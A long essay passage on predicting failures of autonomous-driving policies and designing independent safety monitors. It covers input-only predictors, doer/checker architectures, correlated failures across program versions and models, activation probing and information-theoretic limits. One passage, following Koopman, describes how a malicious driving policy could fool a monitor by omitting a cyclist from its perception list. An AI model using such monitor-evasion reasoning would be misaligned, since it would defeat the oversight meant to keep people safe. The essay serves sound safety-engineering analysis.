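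Only the camera-based model is strictly an input-only predictor, and even its images reveal something about the policy's behavior, because two images taken a second apart differ more when the car is moving faster. On average, the cars began to brake about six seconds before a disengagement. The motion-based predictor relied heavily on low speed, so it missed failures at higher speeds and raised false alarms when a car was driving slowly for harmless reasons. The failures that the camera-based model caught also tended to happen at low speed, so some of its warnings may have been reactions to a car already slowing down for the problem.

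The accuracy figures would also look worse on the road, because half of Kuhn's test examples ended in a disengagement, far more than in ordinary driving. If one moment in a hundred falls in the ten seconds before a disengagement, 10,000 moments include 100 dangerous ones. A predictor that catches 86% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the rest would raise 86 correct alarms and 1,485 false ones, so only about one alarm in eighteen would be correct.

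Kuhn's camera-based predictor did much better than two methods that need no failure data. One of them, ensemble disagreement among five steering networks, reached an AUROC of only 0.635. But Kuhn couldn't run this test on the BMW software, so he trained the five networks on recordings of the cars' successful driving. The comparison shows that a substitute network's uncertainty is a poor predictor of a different system's failures, but not how well the BMW software's own uncertainty would have predicted them.

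### Recognising a bad path

A predictor that also receives the policy's output can find failures in another way. A path that leaves the road is wrong even if nobody knows exactly what the right path was. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) tested this in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, but on forecasts of where other cars would go rather than on the car's own decisions.

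One study paired an accurate but fragile neural network with a sturdier fallback method that assumes drivers want to make progress, keep to the lane and avoid collisions. The goal was to use the network in ordinary situations and switch to the fallback when the network was about to make a large error. One switch was a simple classifier that took the scene and the network's predicted path as input. It learned from cases in which the network's error was more than two standard deviations above average. Another switch used disagreement among five networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

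Sun and colleagues then changed the conditions. They tested on roundabout exits that were missing from the training data, on new maps, and with noise added to the cars' observed positions. The table shows the average forecasting error in metres:

| Change | Network only | Fallback only | Switching by ensemble | Switching by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 2.96 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
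| New maps | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Noisy positions | 7.09 | 1.04 | 2.27 | 1.06 |

On the new exits, the ensemble switch was right 83% of the time and the classifier switch 85%. But switching by ensemble left nearly twice the average error of switching by classifier, because the five networks sometimes predicted similar, badly wrong paths. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training method led all five to similar solutions. When positions were noisy, switching by classifier was no better than always using the fallback.

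The classifier learned from errors the network made on the network's own training data, an approach Hecker and colleagues had avoided. It worked here because the network still made enough large errors in rare situations, such as predicting that a car would drive on when it was waiting at a stop sign. The classifier could learn obvious signs of trouble from these cases, such as a path that leaves the road or ignores a stop sign. Sun and colleagues expect it to miss errors that look plausible. Failures on held-out data probably matter more for catching those, because a network can memorise its training examples and so not make the same subtle errors on them.

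This is stronger support than Hecker's junctions for the claim that predicting failure is easier than driving, because checking a path for gross errors is easier than finding a good one. But if the policy overlooks a cyclist and plans a plausible path towards them, the path itself contains no sign of the error, and recognising it requires much of the same understanding of the scene as driving does.

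### FailureNet

*Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure* (Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2023) presents FailureNet, a predictor that receives only a car's position and heading, twice a second, as the car approaches a junction, and no information about the scene. If the motion looks dangerous, a traffic light warns the other cars. FailureNet is one of the few designs that use a sensor outside the car, in this case a motion-capture system.

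Buckman and colleagues built a one-tenth-scale city to cause failures safely. They added noise to the steering and speed commands, shifted the lane lines that the car detected, raised its target speed from 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second, or let a person drive it recklessly. The best version of FailureNet was right 98.4% of the time on recorded validation data but only 84% when running live in the miniature city. A simpler network without memory fell from 97.4% to 74%, so accuracy on recordings was a poor guide to live accuracy for both networks.

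This version of FailureNet was also right 84% of the time when the car was driving normally, so it raised a false alarm on about one in six of those checks. A simple speed-limit check detected every speeding car but only 8% of cars with shifted lane lines, because the shift didn't affect their speed.

FailureNet shows that motion alone can reveal that a car is faulty, but predicting that a working policy will fail in a particular scene is a different task. Buckman and colleagues assume that a fault lasts for the whole drive, so there is time to notice it. If a car drives perfectly until it reaches a half-blocked lane, FailureNet can't detect the problem beforehand.

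### Hard scenes or this policy's weaknesses?

The main objection to input-only predictors is that they may learn which scenes are hard in general rather than where this particular policy fails. Nearly any policy will have more trouble at a busy junction in the rain than on an empty road. A predictor with few failures to learn from will probably pick up such broad patterns first, and may never learn that this policy also brakes too late behind trailers.

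Supporters can answer that the labels come from the policy whose failures are being predicted. If that policy often fails behind trailers, and the records contain enough examples, a predictor can learn that pattern too. Hecker and colleagues say that a scene's difficulty depends on the driving system, and they don't expect one trained predictor to work for every system.

Their results don't settle the question, though, because they tested only one policy. Kuhn also tested only one, and the choice of examples weakens the evidence further. Random stretches of successful driving are often uneventful, so a predictor could score well just by telling busy streets from quiet ones. Comparing each failure with a success at a similar junction would be a harder test, as would applying a predictor trained on one policy to a different policy.

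Daftry and colleagues present the predictor's independence from the underlying system as an advantage. They repeated their experiment with two other methods of estimating distance, and the predictor again predicted failures better than the systems' own uncertainty estimates did, which suggests the method applies widely. But warnings that apply to any system can reveal less about the one in use.

If the policy is weak, a predictor can still give useful warnings just by detecting difficult scenes. Suppose the policy fails at 200 of 1,000 busy junctions. A predictor that flags every busy junction is right one time in five. If an update reduces the failures to 20, the same predictor is right one time in fifty, although it detects busy junctions as well as before. As policies improve, they fail in a smaller share of hard scenes, and a predictor needs more information about the policy to find those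 failures.

### Newer predictors

The basic method is still in use in 2026, including outside driving. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) trains a policy to steer a robot through blood vessels, runs it in simulation to produce successes and failures, and then trains a separate network to predict failure within the next 20 control steps. Simulation makes failures easy to collect, but all the training examples came from one anatomy and geometrically altered versions of it, so the predictor could learn only the failures that occur in those anatomies.

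Recent work on full-size driving has relied more on the policy's own signals. The probes of Liang and colleagues also learn from recorded failures, but they use activations as input. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, a predictor using the car's state, the route command and the planned path predicted VAD's displacement failures better than one using VAD's planning activations, with an AUROC of 0.924 against 0.868. This supports predictors that work without access to the network, but the better predictor used the policy's output as well as information about the scene.

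The closest successor to Hecker's approach drives a small robot car around an indoor track. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, trained a network to predict from a single camera image whether the car would still be near the centre of the track up to 50 frames later. An overhead camera provided the labels but played no part once the predictor was running. Under normal conditions, the average AUROC was 0.944. Mao and colleagues then tested conditions that were missing from the training data:

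| Condition | Average AUROC | AUROC 50 frames ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.944 | 0.897 |
| Darkness | 0.676 | 0.547 |
| Blurred images | 0.774 | 0.682 |
| Disturbed steering and throttle | 0.763 | 0.710 |
| Processing delays | 0.756 | 0.705 |

The steering and delay tests expose a weakness in the predictor that is unrelated to image quality. The predictor had learned what usually happens after a given image when the car responds normally. When the steering is disturbed, the same stretch of track can lead to a different outcome, and a single image may not show this until the car has drifted.

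The predictor was also too confident under these conditions. To correct this, Mao and colleagues measured how unusual the recent images and the car's behavior were, and reduced the predictor's confidence accordingly. If p is the predicted probability that the car will be safe, the corrected value is

p′ = sigmoid(logit(p) / T)

Logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds, and sigmoid turns it back. T grows as conditions become more unusual. At T = 2, a prediction of 95% falls to about 81%. The full method also averages predictions over slightly altered copies of each image. Across the four unfamiliar conditions, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method.

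This formula never moves a prediction from above 50% to below it, however large T becomes. If the alarm sounds only when the predicted chance of safety drops below half, it still misses any failure that the predictor rated as safe. A stricter alarm threshold would catch some of these failures but cause more false alarms. It would not supply the information that the camera failed to record in the dark, and the policy uses the same camera to steer.

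## The case for a monitor that does not share the policy's faults

A predictor that fails in the same conditions as the policy, such as darkness, gives no warning when one is most needed. Safety engineers try to prevent this by making the check's perception independent of the system's. This check, often called a monitor, can be a learned failure predictor or a fixed rule that every plan must satisfy.

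Advocates of a separate monitor argue that a monitor is most useful when the policy is wrong, because an alarm about a good plan only interrupts the drive. If the policy is wrong because it has misperceived the scene, a monitor that reads the policy's features works from the same error. Xiong and colleagues found this with CATPlan, a monitor of this kind, which missed a bus that the policy had not detected. Advocates conclude that the monitor should have its own sensors, or at least its own model of the scene.

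The middle step covers only some failures, since a policy can also plan a path into a car it has detected. The benefit of a separate monitor depends on how many failures begin with something missing from the policy's features.

### Doers and checkers

Engineers often build such systems from a doer and a checker. The doer produces the plan and may be a large learned network that nobody can fully verify. The checker is simpler and decides whether the plan is safe to carry out. If the checker is reliable, the doer's mistakes should cause delays or discomfort but not accidents.

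Certified control, a design from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, relies on the fact that checking a plan takes much less computation than making one. On the street with the delivery van, the policy has to choose between waiting and going around, and estimate what the cyclist will do. The checker only has to confirm that the planned points keep a safe distance from the van and the cyclist.

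Philip Koopman described himself to Congress as the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2019), he warns against letting the doer overrule the checker in this design. Designers are tempted to allow this because simple checkers are overcautious. For example, a checker that requires a wide gap around every obstacle may keep the car out of an alley only slightly wider than the car. A more permissive checker has to be more complex, which makes it harder to verify. Letting the doer overrule the checker avoids the work of building and verifying a more complex one, but a faulty doer can then mark its own plan as safe.

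Koopman also distrusts self-diagnosis. Some systems send a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that they are working, but a timer can keep sending the signal after much of the driving software has crashed. Even a thorough health check can show only that the software is running as designed, and the design may be unsafe.

To find such weaknesses, he suggests imagining that the doer is malicious and knows everything about the system. If it could cause an accident, the doer matters for safety and needs to be engineered as carefully as the checker.

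A malicious policy could fool a monitor that compares the plan with the policy's own list of road users by leaving a cyclist off the list. It could also fool an internal predictor, since all of the predictor's inputs come from the policy. Real policies are not malicious, so an internal predictor can still catch many failures, but engineers can't use it as a reason to verify the policy less carefully.

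Koopman thinks the doer/checker design could make planning safe, but he expects perception to be harder. A short rule can state how far a car must stay from a cyclist, but no comparably short rule determines whether a patch of pixels is a cyclist.

### What a shared cause costs

Suppose a policy fails once every 10,000 miles, and a monitor misses 1% of those failures at random. A failure without a warning then occurs once every million miles. Now suppose that 20% of the failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun on a shared camera. The monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest, or 20.8% of all failures. A failure without a warning then occurs about once every 48,000 miles.

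In general, the distance is

D = M / (s + (1 − s)q)

where M is the distance between policy failures, s is the share of failures whose cause always blinds the monitor, and q is the share of the remaining failures that it misses. With M at 10,000 miles:

| Failures with a shared cause (s) | Other failures missed (q) | Miles between unwarned failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 2% | 1% | 336,000 |
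| 20% | 1% | 48,000 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 49,800 |
| 0% | 10% | 100,000 |

If a monitor misses 20% of failures because they have causes it shares with the policy, improving it on the other 80% hardly helps. Even if it caught all of those, the average distance between missed failures would only reach 50,000 miles. A crude monitor that misses 10% of failures but shares no causes with the policy would reach 100,000 miles.

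Independence would also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) puts the human rate of injury accidents at about one per 50,000 hours of driving and discusses a target of one serious sensing failure per 10 million hours. At 30 miles per hour, 10 million hours of test driving would cover 300 million miles, and engineers would have to start again after every software update. If two sensing systems each failed once in 10,000 hours, independently, they would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Engineers could test each one separately in far less time. Mobileye, a driving-technology company, says in *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* that this approach can reduce the data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

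The calculation doesn't need perfect independence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make a weaker assumption for Mobileye's sensing systems:

P(A and B fail) ≤ c · P(A fails) · P(B fails)

If c is 1, the two systems fail together no more often than independent systems would. In the example with the 20% shared cause, unwarned failures are about 21 times as common as they would be if the systems were independent, so c would have to be about 21.

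Engineers still have to show that c is small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that extremely reliable programs fail independently. To measure how often two good systems fail together, engineers have to wait for joint failures, which requires the long test that redundancy was meant to replace.

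### Independent checks in standards and products

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, allows engineers to divide a strict safety requirement between two channels and build each to a lower integrity level. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard permits this only if each channel can meet the original requirement by itself. CATPlan would be a poor second channel for avoiding collisions by that criterion, because it depends on the policy to detect other road users. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) likewise gives as a design principle that the main channel and its supervisor should not have common causes of failure.

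*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW applies a form of this in its Personal Pilot L3. The main channel plans from all the sensors combined. Separate safety checks each use a single sensor channel, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if two or more checks detect a violation. Requiring two keeps one faulty sensor from stopping the car.

Mobileye takes the separation further by building one complete driving system that uses only cameras and a separate one that uses lidar (laser ranging). Its reason, given in *When It Comes to AV Safety Experience Counts*, is that combining camera, radar and lidar is good for comfort but bad for safety, because true redundancy needs independent sources of information.

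A car with several systems needs a way to resolve conflicts between their outputs. Three systems can vote on whether to brake, but a vote may not settle the shape of a lane, because each system can give a different answer. Mobileye's *Driving AI* describes a solution in which a primary system and a fallback system each produce a plan, and a guardian checks whether the primary plan is safe. If it isn't, the car follows the fallback plan.

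The design described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is harder to classify. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the paths that the learned model generates, but the decoder that generates those paths also produces signals for validating them. If the network feeding the decoder overlooked a pedestrian, both the paths and the signals might be wrong. That network combines cameras, lidar and radar, which makes a complete miss less likely. Waymo doesn't specify whether the validation layer has its own perception. Waymo reports over 100 million autonomous miles with less than a tenth of the serious-injury crashes of human drivers. This is good evidence for the safety of the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

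*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a second path that uses no AI. Several learned perception models vote in the main path, while a deterministic program provides a fallback. This could protect against errors that learned models share, although a simple program will probably recognise less of the scene.

A monitor with its own perception system also makes mistakes. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several such designs, warns that harmless differences between two perception systems can trigger the fallback and stop the car. If a monitor wrongly detects an obstacle once every 1,000 miles and the policy fails once every 10,000, the car will make ten unnecessary stops for every real failure. Making the monitor agree with the policy more often reduces these stops, but it may also remove the differences that let it catch the policy's failures.

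### The colliding car in the activations

The missed bus is a single example. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines more systematically how well policies represent the vehicles around them, including those they are about to hit.

They trained two small policies on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One learned by imitating human drivers in up to 80,000 scenes. The other learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in simulation, on up to 10,000 scenes. They also studied SMART, an existing model that learned by imitation to predict the paths of several vehicles at once. The models received the states of the surrounding vehicles directly instead of camera images, so they could not overlook a bus the way a camera-based policy can.

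Jeon and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations to predict where each surrounding vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They divided the area around the policy's own car into a grid of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each square and picks the square with the highest sum.

They then ran the two policies in simulation and compared the probe's signal before a collision with its average over whole drives. For each square, the relative change was

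(w − a) / a

where w is the probability that the probe assigned to the correct square shortly before a collision, and a is the average for that square. If the policy anticipated the danger, the signal should have risen early around the other car.

For the imitation policy, the pattern stayed weak and scattered four, three and two seconds before the collision. It became clearly concentrated near the policy's own car only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it collided less often, so many of the squares had too little data.

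A warning one second before a collision is usually too late. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 7 metres. An automatic brake that reacted at once could just avoid a stationary car 10 metres ahead, but a person would hardly have time to react. At 20 metres per second, the car needs about 29 metres to stop, but one second of warning gives it only 20.

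These results support a separate model more than separate sensors. The policies received the other vehicles' states throughout, so their inputs probably contained the information needed to anticipate many of the collisions. A simple program that extrapolated each vehicle's motion might have warned of these collisions earlier, though Jeon and colleagues didn't test one.

### Removing vehicles and changing predictions

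Jeon and colleagues also removed randomly chosen vehicles from 10,000 test scenes. When no other vehicles remained, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should be easier with less traffic. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more data.

The training recordings nearly always contained other traffic, and the policies had apparently come to rely on it, possibly because the surrounding cars helped show where the road went. The activations related to other vehicles that an internal predictor would use therefore represent both threats and habits from the training data, and those habits can fail on an empty road.

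The next experiment tested whether the policies' plans depended on what they represented about other vehicles. Jeon and colleagues changed the features of a surrounding vehicle in an early layer:

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σ wₛ

Here g denotes the vehicle's original features, and wₛ is the probe's direction for a chosen future position at time s. The formula averages these directions over the |S| future times, and α sets the strength of the change. A second probe in a later layer then decoded the policy's plan for its own car.

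In some scenes, the researchers moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would adapt. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan would improve. The table shows how often the plan changed as intended:

| Model | Plan adapted to a new prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
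| Reinforcement-learning policy | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

Each model's plans changed in slightly more than 60% of cases. The imitation policy changed its route successfully in 20 of 23 attempts, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases that called for it.

So the later layers can often use better information about other vehicles, which suggests that some bad plans result from bad predictions earlier in the network, as the independence argument assumes. But the evidence concerns plans decoded by a probe. Jeon and colleagues did not let the cars drive with the changed features, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes would have prevented collisions. There were also few corrections, especially for the reinforcement-learning policy, which had five.

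### What a weak probe can show

If a probe can predict another car's position from the activations in new scenes, the activations contain information about that position. If it can't, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't decode.

The probes for surrounding vehicles performed poorly. For the imitation policy, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged below 10% across the squares. Probes trained directly on the policy's inputs did even worse, although those inputs covered several recent moments and should have been enough to estimate roughly where most cars would be a second later. The low scores must therefore partly reflect the limits of a linear probe.

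The coarse grid adds to the problem. A square 12.5 metres wide can cover three lanes, so a car about to cut in and one staying in the next lane may fall in the same square. The probes also learned mostly from ordinary traffic, so they may miss the signs of a rare collision.

However, the same kind of probe predicted the imitation policy's own future position with an F1 score above 50%, so the method can work on these activations. The policy seems to represent its own path in a much more accessible form than the paths of other vehicles. Its early layers also held slightly more information about other vehicles than its late layers, which is a reason not to rely only on features from just before the plan.

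The late signal therefore shows only that this probe could not detect a clear warning earlier. The activations may still have contained one, and a probe trained directly on failures might do better. Liang and colleagues trained such probes on a different policy and still got useful predictions with a three-second window. Information is unavailable to every internal predictor only if the network gives different scenes the same features, and a weak linear probe can't show that it does.

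### Twenty-seven programs

A separate monitor has its own weights and perhaps its own sensors, but it can still fail in the same scenes as the policy. Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks drove cars, when they hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and using the majority output.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

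The programs were good. Six never failed, and all 27 were right in more than 99% of cases. If failures were independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same case would be

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million cases. There were 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

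The overlap was extreme for one pair of programs. A program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. The Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed.

About half of the mistakes in the code occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson attribute such mistakes to parts of the problem that are hard for everyone, not to flaws in the specification.

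This explains how systems can fail together without any contact between their developers. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard and two models each fail in half of them, while each fails in only 0.1% of the others. Within each group of scenes, their failures are unrelated. In 100,000 scenes, each model fails about 600 times, and independence across all scenes predicts about 4 joint failures. But the 1,000 hard scenes alone produce 250. In general,

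P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

where θ is the chance that a model fails in a given scene. The more scenes differ in difficulty, the more often both models fail together. A half-blocked lane in heavy rain may be hard for a monitor for the same reasons that it is hard for the policy.

Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original study covered one small problem, and they had concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that they are useless.

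*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. These programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Using different AI systems or programming languages did not remove the shared failures. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

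Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. A majority vote could correct a mistake that only one program made, but not one that two members shared. A driving monitor can likewise be worth having even if it shares some of the policy's blind spots, provided engineers account for those shared blind spots when they estimate its benefit.

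### Correlated errors in neural networks

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a similar overlap between language models, comparing hundreds of them on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If driving models behave similarly, better policies and monitors could share more of their remaining failures.

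Models also tend to make similar errors on numerical questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the effect of extreme values. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family, so choosing a monitor from a different developer may not help much.

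*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of such a correlation comes from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction.

All of these models worked from text, and the models in each comparison answered the same questions. A driving monitor that uses different sensors from the policy's has different information, so the two may share fewer errors. For example, low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects radar. However, fog can degrade both cameras and lidar, and two networks trained on the same recorded drives may both fail on an overturned truck, whatever sensors they use. The five forecasting networks that Sun and colleagues compared also shared some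 of their worst errors.

Developers can check for a large overlap by running the monitor on recorded policy failures. Out of 100 failures, an independent monitor with a 1% miss rate should miss about one, while the monitor with the 20% shared cause should miss about 21. Proving that the overlap is very small is much harder. A monitor that catches all of 300 recorded failures could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. Some of the recorded failures also have to come from sources that don't rely on either system, such as crash reports, because a near miss that both systems overlooked may never have been recorded.

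## Whether activations can hold information that inputs and outputs lack

If a frozen policy uses no randomness, the same inputs always produce the same activations. In principle, a predictor could therefore compute from the inputs anything that the activations reveal about a coming failure. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

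The inequality applies to an ideal predictor with access to every input. A real predictor may not have all the inputs, enough examples or enough computing power, and in those cases activations can help.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a policy fails with probability p, the uncertainty about failure F is

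H(F) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The information that a signal X carries about failure is the average amount by which knowing X reduces this uncertainty:

I(F; X) = H(F) − H(F | X)

Let X be everything the policy has received so far and Z its activations, a fixed function of X. The inequality is then

I(F; Z) ≤ I(F; X)

The proof adds up the information in X and Z together in two ways, starting with X or starting with Z:

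I(F; X) + I(F; Z | X) = I(F; Z) + I(F; X | Z)

Here I(F; Z | X) is the information Z adds about F once X is known. Z can be computed from X, so this term is zero. The last term is the information X adds about F once Z is known. It can't be negative, so I(F; X) is at least as large as I(F; Z).

The same argument applies to the step from activations to output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses it to distinguish the information available in a model's activations from the part that its answer uses. For a policy without randomness, the activations therefore carry no more information about failure than the inputs and no less than the plan. A predictor that reads the activations can have an advantage over one that reads only the plan, but in principle not over one that reads all the inputs.

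*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) gives a version of the inequality for yes-or-no predictions. The best possible classifier makes at least as many errors on processed data as on the original.

These results assume that the predictor receives all the inputs that affect the policy, including past ones, and can use all the information in them. They also assume that the activations don't depend on anything else relevant to failure, such as random numbers that influence the plan too.

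### A trailer that looks like a clear road

Suppose a policy encounters four equally common types of scene and fails in only one. Its activations are the same for the first two:

| Scene | Activations | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road under a bright sky | Pattern A | Drive on | Success |
| White trailer across the road under a bright sky | Pattern A | Drive on | Collision |
| Red traffic light | Pattern B | Stop | Success |
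| Cyclist ahead | Pattern C | Slow down | Success |

The policy fails a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about failure is 0.811 bits. The input identifies the scene, which removes all of this uncertainty. Patterns B and C also remove all of it, but pattern A leaves an even chance of a collision, which is one bit. Pattern A occurs half the time, so 0.5 bits remain on average, and the activations carry only 0.311 bits about failure. The plan carries the same 0.311 bits, because the policy drives on in both scenes with pattern A.

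An ideal predictor that reads the input has an AUROC of 1. One that reads the activations must give the trailer and the clear road the same score, though it can score both above the other two scenes. A tie counts as half a correct comparison, so its AUROC is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.83. That is higher than the 0.706 CATPlan reached in simulation, but if the predictor warns of the trailer, it also gives a false alarm on every clear road. If it must answer yes or no, it is wrong at least 25% of the time, no better than always predicting no failure.

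### How features merge

Networks can learn to give very different inputs nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse. Imitation training rewards a driving policy for distinguishing scenes in which human drivers acted differently. If the training data contain no trailers extending across the road, training does little to make the policy learn features that separate a white trailer from a bright sky.

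van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied image classifiers that end in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input gets further from the training examples. The Gaussian process compares features instead of images, so it stays confident about an unfamiliar image if the network gives it familiar features. Training even encouraged this, because the training objective included a penalty that shrank as features became more alike.

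They tested whether the models could distinguish familiar photographs of animals and vehicles from unfamiliar images of house numbers. One model classified the familiar photographs with 93.6% accuracy, but its AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar images was 0.498, the same as guessing. A constraint on the features raised this to 0.959:

a · d(x, x′) ≤ d(z, z′) ≤ b · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two inputs or between their features, and a and b are positive constants. The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The two versions also differed in network design, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

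CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and text, also represents some visibly different images almost identically. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found pairs of such images whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP's features but below 0.6 in those of a second network, DINOv2. A predictor that uses a different network's features can therefore separate some scenes that the policy's own features nearly merge.

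Exact merging is probably rare. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final activations. It reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. If no two inputs share the same activations, the activations carry exactly as much information as the inputs, and the inequality becomes an equality.

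However, the proof covers text built from a finite vocabulary and networks made of smooth functions. It doesn't cover rounding the numbers to save memory, or a driving policy that condenses images from six cameras into a few hundred numbers. Even where activations differ, the difference may be too small for a predictor to learn. In the trailer example, the predictor would have to separate the two patterns after seeing a realistic number of collisions.

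### Policies that choose at random

Some policies produce different plans for the same scene. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model from NVIDIA that first writes a short explanation of its decision. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes, a second network then starts from random noise and transforms it in several steps into the accelerations and curves of a path. The activations in this second network depend on both the inputs x and the noise r:

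z = g(x, r)

Suppose such a policy approaches the delivery van while the cyclist is coming the other way. Half of the noise samples lead it to wait behind the van, and the other half lead it into the cyclist. An input-only predictor can infer from the scene that the risk is 50%, which may be reason enough for a warning, but it can't predict which path the policy will take. Its AUROC across repeats of this scene is therefore 0.5. An output-based predictor can reach 1 because the plan specifies the path.

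Activations can also reveal the choice, but only after the noise has entered the network, so an internal predictor gains very little time. In Alpamayo-R1, the five steps from noise to path take 8.75 milliseconds in total. Even a predictor that detected the collision path during the first step would gain less than 9 milliseconds over one that used the finished plan. At 10 metres per second, the car travels about 9 centimetres in that time.

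The noise may affect both which path a policy takes and how well it performs. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) proposes that a frozen robot policy can do better on a task with one well-chosen noise vector than with fresh noise each time. If so, a predictor could also learn from the noise.

Computers usually generate such noise with a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports a check in which Alpamayo produced the same path when rerun with the same seed. A predictor that has the seed can treat the noise as another input, so the inequality applies again. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that without the seed, a strong generator's output looks random to any observer with realistic computing power.

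### Memory that the predictor cannot see

A policy can also depend on earlier inputs. Suppose the cyclist passes behind the van and disappears from view. If the policy has stored the cyclist's presence, its activations differ from what they would be if no cyclist had appeared, even though the current image is the same. A predictor that reads only this image can't distinguish the two cases, so activations can add information that the image lacks.

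Giving the predictor the same history as the policy removes the activations' advantage. VAD uses two seconds of images, which a predictor can easily store. The history is harder to match when a policy's memory reaches back to the start of the drive. Activations can also hold other information that the predictor lacks, such as whether a camera frame failed to reach the policy.

An outside predictor can also have a longer memory than the policy. VAD uses only the last two seconds of images, so if the cyclist has been hidden for three seconds, none of those images show the cyclist. A predictor that stores five seconds of images still has some from before the cyclist was hidden, and VAD's activations lack that information.

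### Usable information

A predictor may receive all the relevant information and still be unable to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted enemy messages. The messages reveal the enemy's plans in principle, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an analyst learns almost nothing from them until someone does.

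Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer can use, for example all linear probes. They first find the smallest average error that any predictor f in V can achieve:

H_V(F | X) = smallest average of −log₂ f(F | X)

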